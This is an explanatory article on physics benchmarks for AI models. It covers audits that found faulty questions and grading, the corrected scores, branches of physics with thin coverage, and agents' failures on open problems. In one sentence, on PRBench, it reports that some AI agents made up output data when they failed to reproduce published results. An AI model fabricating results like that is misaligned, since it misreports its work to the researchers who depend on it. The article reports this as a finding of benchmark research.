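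Reviewing only the failures also misses faulty questions that the model passed. Where reviewers checked questions regardless of the model's answers, they found faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark and 38% of CritPt. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched a wrong reference answer in one of the other four sets, that question stayed in and counted as correct. Truong and colleagues' statistical method, which resembles the one Land and Bikel applied to GPQA, would catch some of these because it doesn't depend on one model's failures. On nine benchmarks, reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions it flagged.

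Selecting questions by one model's failures also favors that model. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 all scored 47% on the Humanity's Last Exam questions before the correction, and 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8% after it. GPT-5.6-Sol's accepted answers fell by 17, Fable 5's by 29 and Kimi K3's by 42, presumably because Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had been credited on some of the removed questions. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better at physics.

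CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison of the six because it lost only one question and used the same marking procedure before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.2% overall on the repaired version. Even if it answered the 20 untouched questions correctly on every attempt, it must have been right on at least 78% of its attempts at the 29 repaired ones. Most of its trouble with those questions therefore came from their wording or their reference answers, unless the repairs made the physics easier.

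The repairs can be small. One question lists four statements about the quantum Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, and asks which are true. The reference answer was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol answered (a) and (b). According to statement (c), the correlation between distant spins falls to zero when a certain field is on. This is false as printed, because the correlation settles at a value above zero. It is true of the "connected" correlation, which subtracts that value. The reviewer reworded (c) to refer to the connected correlation, and the reference answer became (a), (b) and (c). The new wording gives the solver a slight hint but tests the same physics.

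### CritPt without the official answers

CritPt's reference answers are private, so the reviewers solved the challenges themselves and marked against their own answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges before any questions were repaired, and the repairs added only about 5 points. Ansari and colleagues conclude that differences in evaluation account for most of the gap between 32.3% and 87.5%, and that faulty wording matters less.

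"Differences in evaluation" covers several changes made together. The auditors used 56 challenges instead of 70, gave the model tools, and replaced the reference answers and the grader. The published figures are enough to test two of these changes.

The choice of challenges can't explain the gap. If GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt at the 14 challenges reviewers left out, it would still have scored 66%, twice its official score.

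Tools probably explain part of the rise, because the auditors ran GPT-5.6-Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while the official test used no agent program. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, and its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. It would have scored 42% even if every missing challenge had been counted as wrong. A large part of the rise must therefore come from the reference answers and the marking.

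It is less clear whose answers and marking were at fault. Each CritPt challenge had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools but had to verify the results personally. If some reviewers relied too heavily on a model, its mistakes could have entered the new reference answers, and a similar model would then get credit for repeating them. The official server is also probably stricter than a language model that compares two answers by reading them. Only a challenge-by-challenge comparison of the two sets of answers could settle this, and the makers would have to agree to it.

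Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 separately reports a similar result. It describes CritPT-Corrected, an internal version of the benchmark in which experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) because of ambiguity, missing information or typing errors. The Yale reviewers found a similar share of faulty statements, 38%. Fable 5.1, using tools, averaged 88.4% on this corrected version over 16 attempts per problem. Claude Opus 4.8, also made by Anthropic, graded the answers, so this score would benefit from an outside check.

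The six benchmark teams don't seem to have replied to the audit directly, but two have issued corrected sets, HLE-Diamond (a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam) and CritPt v2. Early results on CritPt v2 support the auditors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven frontier models solved 30 of the 70 v2 problems on all five attempts at its release. Each must therefore have scored at least 43%, while the best score on the original set is 35.7%. Models can run code on v2, which may explain part of the difference.

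### The same problem in scientific coding

SciCode, a benchmark from 2024, asks models to turn research problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science into working programs. By mid-2026 the best models all scored just below 60% on its subproblems, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same as its predecessor. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which cause the tests to reject correct programs. Spotting 150 of those 192 took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

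The largest group, with 77 cases, is unstated conventions, which was also the fault in the Kitaev question. One problem requires a QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two factors, Q and R. Flipping the signs of Q's last column and R's last row leaves the product QR unchanged, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3). The test accepted only one choice of sign, but the problem statement didn't include it.

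Other tests were impossibly strict. One on the helium atom required agreement to one part in 10^15, which is about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, so two correct programs could disagree because they rounded differently. Another required the result produced by one particular sequence of random numbers. The corrected test checks that the average energy is close enough to helium's known value.

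SciCode's scoring magnifies these faults because a problem counts as solved only if every subproblem passes. Problems have about 4.5 subproblems on average, and later steps build on earlier ones. Defects that reject correct programs affected 58 of the 64 problems in the corrected set. Hu and colleagues dropped one other problem because it had no unique answer.

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
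|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

Both scores cover the same 64 problems, so dropped questions can't have raised them. GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving 15 problems to 59. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth among the 12 models tested, but its original lead was only one problem and most results come from a single run, so the change in order means little.

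The corrections could have made the problems easier, since many add information. A second specialist checked each change, but all the reviewers were on the team that wrote the paper. The best evidence that the problems are still difficult comes from a harder version of the test, which withholds the expert-written background normally given with each step. GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of the corrected problems in that version, compared with 90.6% when it had the background.

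Artificial Analysis (2026) has also changed its own marking of SciCode so that slow but correct programs no longer count as failures.

### The mistakes that remained

The six corrected physics sets contain 462 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts on 45 of them, 19 of which come from Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers had labelled only 12 of the 116 questions remaining in that set, so at least seven of the 19 had not been through the original review, and some could still be faulty. Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns among the 45.

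Sometimes the model works out everything it needs and then answers a related question instead. One question concerns vacuum diagrams, which represent terms in a calculation in quantum field theory. Each diagram has a whole number called a symmetry factor, and the question asks for the sum of three of these factors. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then added their reciprocals and got 35/384. Physicists divide by symmetry factors when they use these diagrams, so the model may have followed the usual calculation instead of the one requested. In a PHYBench problem on the interference of sodium light, all four attempts used a wavelength despite an instruction to exclude it.

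Models made a similar mistake in the SciCode tests without background. One problem specified an unusual form of the equations for a standard numerical method, but GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook form.

The second pattern is drawing a conclusion that holds for only some of the cases the question allows. All four attempts at a CMT-Benchmark question accepted its claim that a certain system of electrons is superconducting. But the question allows the hopping strength to be zero, and electrons that can't move from site to site can't form a superconductor. In a CritPt challenge about how particles respond to light, all four attempts left out the complex phase of some of the parameters. That phase can change the sign of the predicted coupling and the points where it vanishes.

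The third is a correct result used where it doesn't apply. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied a center-of-mass argument to where the fragments land. The center of mass keeps to the original path only until the first fragment hits the ground. Suppose a shell moving horizontally at 10 m/s, 20 m above the ground, splits into two equal pieces, one thrown straight up and the other straight down, each at 10 m/s relative to the shell. With g = 10 m/s², the unbroken shell would have landed 20 m further on, but the pieces land 12.4 m and 32.4 m further on, an average of 22.4 m. In another question, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a published paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

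Ansari and colleagues also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents, using the kind of setup that has worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than they had in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems.

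## Where is coverage of advanced physics still thin?

Leading models solve most physics benchmark questions once faulty questions and marking are corrected, so the remaining doubt is about what the benchmarks leave out. Some branches of physics have almost no research-level questions, and the benchmarks hardly test several things that physicists do every day.

### Counts by branch

The table below uses the benchmarks' own subject labels. The undergraduate column comes from *UGPhysics*, whose published list counts each problem once per language, so the figures here are half the published ones. The qualifying column comes from the PHYSICS set of Zhao and colleagues. The CritPt figures in the research column come from Zhu and colleagues, who place 33 of their 71 challenges in more than one area.

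The PRL-Bench figures are estimates based on its published scores. PRL-Bench reports an overall score and five subfield scores for each of six models, and only certain subfield sizes make the subfield scores consistent with the overall ones. A split of 38, 30, 16, 8 and 8 tasks reproduces all six overall scores to within 0.03 points.

| Branch | Undergraduate | Qualifying | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
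| Mechanics | 1,078 | 188 | CritPt 4 (nonlinear dynamics) |
| Electromagnetism | 574 | 211 | No label |
| Quantum mechanics | 1,019 | 188 | CritPt 17, PRL-Bench about 38 (mostly quantum information) |
| Statistical physics and thermodynamics | 932 | 182 | CritPt 9, PRL-Bench about 8 |
| Relativity | 202 | No label | Counted with astrophysics |
| Particle physics and field theory | Possibly among the 962 | No label | CritPt 10, PRL-Bench about 8, most of TPBench's 57 |
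| Condensed matter | Among the 962 | No label | CritPt 25, CMT-Benchmark 50, PRL-Bench about 30 |
| Atomic and optical | At least 671 | 265 | CritPt 14 |
| Astrophysics | 5 (cosmology) | No label | CritPt 9 (with gravitation), PRL-Bench about 16 |
| Fluids and plasma | 77 (fluids) | No label | CritPt 2 (fluids) |
| Nuclear physics | Possibly among the 962 | No label | CritPt 7 |
| Biophysics | No label | No label | CritPt 2 |

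The 962 problems are from UGPhysics and cover the rest of atomic physics as well as solid-state and semiconductor physics, which the table doesn't divide further. "No label" means only that the benchmark has no heading for the branch. Qualifying examinations often include nuclear physics, so some of the PHYSICS problems labelled atomic may be nuclear. Research in electromagnetism is usually called something else, such as optics or plasma physics, so the gap in that row is probably smaller than it looks.

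Condensed matter has about 105 research-level questions, while fluid dynamics and biophysics have two CritPt challenges each. A model that attempts each fluid dynamics challenge once can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on that topic. General relativity, a standard graduate course, accounts for 18 of the 5,520 undergraduate problems and has no label in PHYSICS. Plasma physics is missing from all three columns of the table. The table also omits TheoPhysEval, whose 50 problems range from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. Including them would fill some of these gaps, though probably with only a few problems each.

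Thin coverage also makes it hard to tell which subjects models are weak in. All six models tested on PRL-Bench scored 3 to 17 points lower in statistical physics than in condensed matter. The researchers suggest that problems in statistical physics and astrophysics are less standardized and so less well covered in training data. That may be right, but all six models took the same eight or so statistical physics tasks, so a few unusually hard ones would produce the same pattern.

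### Setting up the problem

The diving problem in PRISM-Physics states that buoyancy cancels the diver's weight and that drag grows with the square of the speed, and it gives the drag coefficient. The solver only has to do one short integral. A physicist advising a town on how deep its diving pool should be would be given none of this. They would have to choose a drag law, decide whether buoyancy matters and settle on a safe speed at the bottom, and those choices would affect the answer more than the integral does.

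PRL-Bench comes closer to this than most sets because it gives the model a motivation and a goal but leaves the method open. Most language models err most often by choosing the wrong physical model or formula. The goal is still precise, though, and the task must contain enough information to make the answer unique.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the same skill in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solves about three-quarters of their problems. They sorted 173 of its wrong answers by cause:

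| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong physical law, or a missing effect | 23.1% |
| Misread figure | 20.2% |
| Calculation error | 16.2% |
| Right physics, answer in the wrong form | 16.2% |
| Unjustified assumption | 11.0% |
| Misunderstood question | 11.0% |
| Incomplete answer | 2.3% |

One of the unjustified assumptions concerned the Doppler effect. The model correctly identified the relativistic formula, then dropped the Lorentz factor because of a guess about which textbook chapter the problem came from. The grader caught this approximation because it changed the answer. A benchmark that grades only final answers gives full credit when an unjustified approximation leaves the answer unchanged.

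Showing the justification can even cost marks. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about a polymer, modeled as n rigid links of length ℓ and isolated from its surroundings. It asks for the force between the ends when their separation x is small. GPT-5.6-Sol gave a fuller expression,

$$F = 3E(0)\,\frac{x}{L^2}\,e^{3x^2/(2L^2)}$$

directed inward, where L = nℓ is the chain's full length and E(0) its kinetic energy at zero extension. It then gave the simple form for small x, without the exponential. When the ends are a tenth of L apart, the exponential changes the force by only 1.5%. The reference answer was the simple form, and the original grader still marked the reply wrong, as Ansari and colleagues report. Benchmarks that score steps, such as PRISM-Physics and PhysElite, can give credit for a stated condition. None of them requires the solver to estimate the size of what an approximation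 leaves out.

No physics benchmark in the table deliberately tests whether a model can identify a question that has no answer, though the Yale audit contains some accidental tests. One PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving enough information to determine it. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly said so, but was marked wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

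A less clear-cut UGPhysics question in the audit asks whether, for some starting conditions, a particle on a spring can return to equilibrium faster with light damping than with critical damping. If released from rest, a critically damped particle approaches equilibrium but never reaches it, while a lightly damped one reaches it in a finite time and then overshoots. The answer is therefore yes if "return" means reaching equilibrium and no if it means settling there. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes, and the reference answer was no. The best reply would have pointed out the ambiguity, but the true-or-false format doesn't allow that.

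A model earns no credit for objecting to a faulty question on either the original benchmarks or the corrected ones, since the corrections removed or repaired those questions. The nearest existing test is Eltahir and colleagues' set of GPQA questions with the correct option deleted. The Yale repairs could supply a better test, because CMT-Benchmark and CritPt now have 48 questions in both a defective and a repaired version. A tester could leave out the questions where only the reference answer was wrong, give a model both versions of the rest, and award the point only if it objected to the defective version and solved the repaired one.

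### Derivations without a short answer

Benchmark makers have mostly removed proofs and explanations, as UGPhysics and PHYSICS both did. Zhao and colleagues kept 223 answers written in words, but these are short conclusions that a grader can compare with a reference. Their paper leaves grading derivations and proofs to future work.

Some models are weakest at long derivations, so the omission matters. On PRL-Bench, derivation errors (invented formulas or unjustified steps) made up about 8% to 13% of most models' mistakes overall. In high-energy physics, which depends heavily on long symbolic calculations, the share was 17% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

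PRL-Bench grades intermediate steps against a rubric and FrontierPhysics requires a manuscript, so both test more than the final formula. Their weakness is that a person or model has to judge an argument that may differ from the one the rubric's writer expected.

Mathematicians can avoid that judgement by translating a proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Physics has no equivalent in general use. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a project on autonomous agents for theoretical physics, argues that this is why the subject is so hard for agents. Theorists usually can't test a step by experiment, and they rarely write their arguments formally enough for a proof checker. There are exceptions, and formalizing one physics proof in Lean exposed an error in it.

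### Simulations, data and experiments

Numerical work has more tests than any of the skills above. SciCode grades programs, and TheoPhysEval lets models run code for hours. *PRBench* (2026) requires agents to reproduce the results of 30 published papers from 11 subfields, including nuclear and plasma physics. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%, and no agent reproduced a whole paper. Agents implemented formulas wrongly, couldn't debug their simulations, and in some cases made up the output data. GPT-5.3-Codex is now an older model. *PRBench* also averages fewer than three papers per subfield, too few to show much about any one branch.

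Simulation tasks are spread as unevenly across subfields as the other questions. Deng, Wang and colleagues' *QMP-Bench* contains 100 simulation tasks from 21 articles, all in quantum many-body physics, which overlaps heavily with condensed matter. PRL-Bench excludes papers that needed specialized software or heavy computing, which rules out much of fluid and plasma physics.

Terminal-Bench-Science, released in August 2026, is the broadest benchmark of scientific computing. An AI agent works at the command line, and task-specific tests check the files it produces. Terminal-Bench, the group that builds it with Stanford University researchers, lists simulation, fitting models to data, sensor calibration, signal processing and image reconstruction among its task types.

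The first version has 70 tasks in five domains. Snorkel AI, a data company, counts 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in the mathematical sciences, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences. The group's call for contributions includes astronomy, chemistry and materials in the physical sciences along with physics, so physics has fewer than 17 tasks.

Claude Opus 5 completed 30.0% of the tasks at release, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%, averaged over three attempts. Newer models have probably done better. The scores are low partly by design, because reviewers rejected tasks that leading models already solved easily and used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty. The domain scores are imprecise, since a score near 30% on 17 tasks has a standard error of up to 11 points.

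Artificial Analysis gives Terminal-Bench-Science 15% of the weight in its index of model ability and gives the hard subset of CritPt v2 10%. These two benchmarks make up the index's whole science category, so the index tests physics with only 40 theory-heavy challenges and a handful of computing tasks.

Terminal-Bench-Science is meant to encourage agents that can carry out demanding workflows, so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results. By design, it doesn't test whether an agent can choose a problem, so an agent that passed every task would have shown only that it can do well-specified work.

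Figures are a smaller gap than they were. About a quarter of the PHYSICS problems include one. The 22 open-weight models that can read images scored 7.3 points lower on those problems, on average, than on the rest, but the four OpenAI models scored 1.7 points higher. Judging by its published scores, GPT-6 Astra solved about 93% of the test problems with figures. Misreading a figure can still cause many errors in a weaker model. Two circuit diagrams accounted for 17 of the 35 figure errors in Qwen3.5-9B's sample.

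These are textbook figures, however, drawn to show exactly what the solver needs. A detector image or a noisy spectrum also contains background, faulty channels and effects unrelated to the question. The sensor and signal-processing tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science test some of this. VIALS tests models on scientific images, but its published samples are all biological.

Experimental design has the least coverage. Zhu and colleagues label some CritPt challenges experimental, but acknowledge that these can't require a model to operate equipment. The challenges can cover how to design or interpret an experiment under realistic constraints, but each answer has to be a number, a formula or a program. PRL-Bench excluded papers that were mainly experimental.

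Simulated worlds are a partial substitute for real experiments. In one such test, an agent chooses experiments in an invented universe, watches how particles move and has to work out the law behind the motion. The strongest of 11 leading models passed half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. The test requires models to choose the next measurement, which almost no other test does. But it leaves out problems such as misaligned mirrors and drifting temperatures, which take up much of an experimenter's time.

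### Why the gaps persist

Most of these omissions arise because every question must have one checkable answer. This rule excludes proofs and explanations from the undergraduate and qualifying sets, and estimates from the undergraduate set. At research level it also limits what writers can ask. To prevent guessing, CritPt's writers had to avoid the universal quantities that many condensed-matter systems share and ask instead for quantities that depend on a system's details, which physicists often find less interesting.

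Coverage also depends on who is available to write and check questions. CritPt's contributors wrote problems from their own research, so its 25 condensed matter challenges and two fluid challenges partly reflect who took part. Even with about 40 people, the Yale auditors could review only 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges. A benchmark that covered every branch evenly would need reviewers from more than one physics department.

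Verification also takes a lot of expert time. Raising each of CritPt's 11 areas to 25 challenges, the number in condensed matter, would take about 108 more if new challenges overlapped areas as much as the present ones do. At 40 hours of expert review each, the minimum Epoch AI gives, that is about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one physicist. Even then, a score near 50% on an area's 25 challenges would have a standard error of up to 10 points.

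Computing tasks are no easier to get right. Terminal-Bench-Science approved 464 of 920 proposals. Contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and reviewers accepted 70.

### Agents on open problems

Open problems avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody can have memorized the answers and no benchmark maker has simplified the questions. However, the Yale team reported that its agents fully solved none of the open problems they tried in theoretical physics and made less progress than such agents had in mathematics.

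The trial was small, and the paper is short and doesn't name the problems or say how long the agents ran. The choice of problems could decide the result, since open problems range from an unfinished calculation to quantum gravity. Still, the result contrasts sharply with mathematics, where AI systems have resolved longstanding conjectures. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. That problem comes from physics, but it is a precise mathematical statement, and anyone who can follow the proof can check it.

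Physicists also published results in 2026 that they had obtained with AI help. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that certain scattering amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, are not zero, although a standard textbook argument implies that they are. Physicists use such amplitudes to calculate the probability of a collision's outcome. Hugging Face lists a related result for gravitons. Matthew Schwartz published a particle physics calculation and an essay on the work, subtitled "The AI grad student". Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff reported solving an open problem in theoretical physics.

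These successes are compatible with the Yale failures. Ansari and colleagues describe the work of Schwartz and of Brenner's team as relying on expert guidance or external verification. This provides the feedback that Hugging Face finds missing when agents work alone. A physicist supervising a model can choose a tractable question, notice when the model goes wrong and test a formula against known cases.

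The comparison is also skewed because researchers seldom write papers about collaborations that failed, so the published results can't show how often a model fails on similar problems. The Yale trial is unusual in reporting failures. A fair estimate of the failure rate would need a list of open problems fixed in advance, with every attempt recorded.
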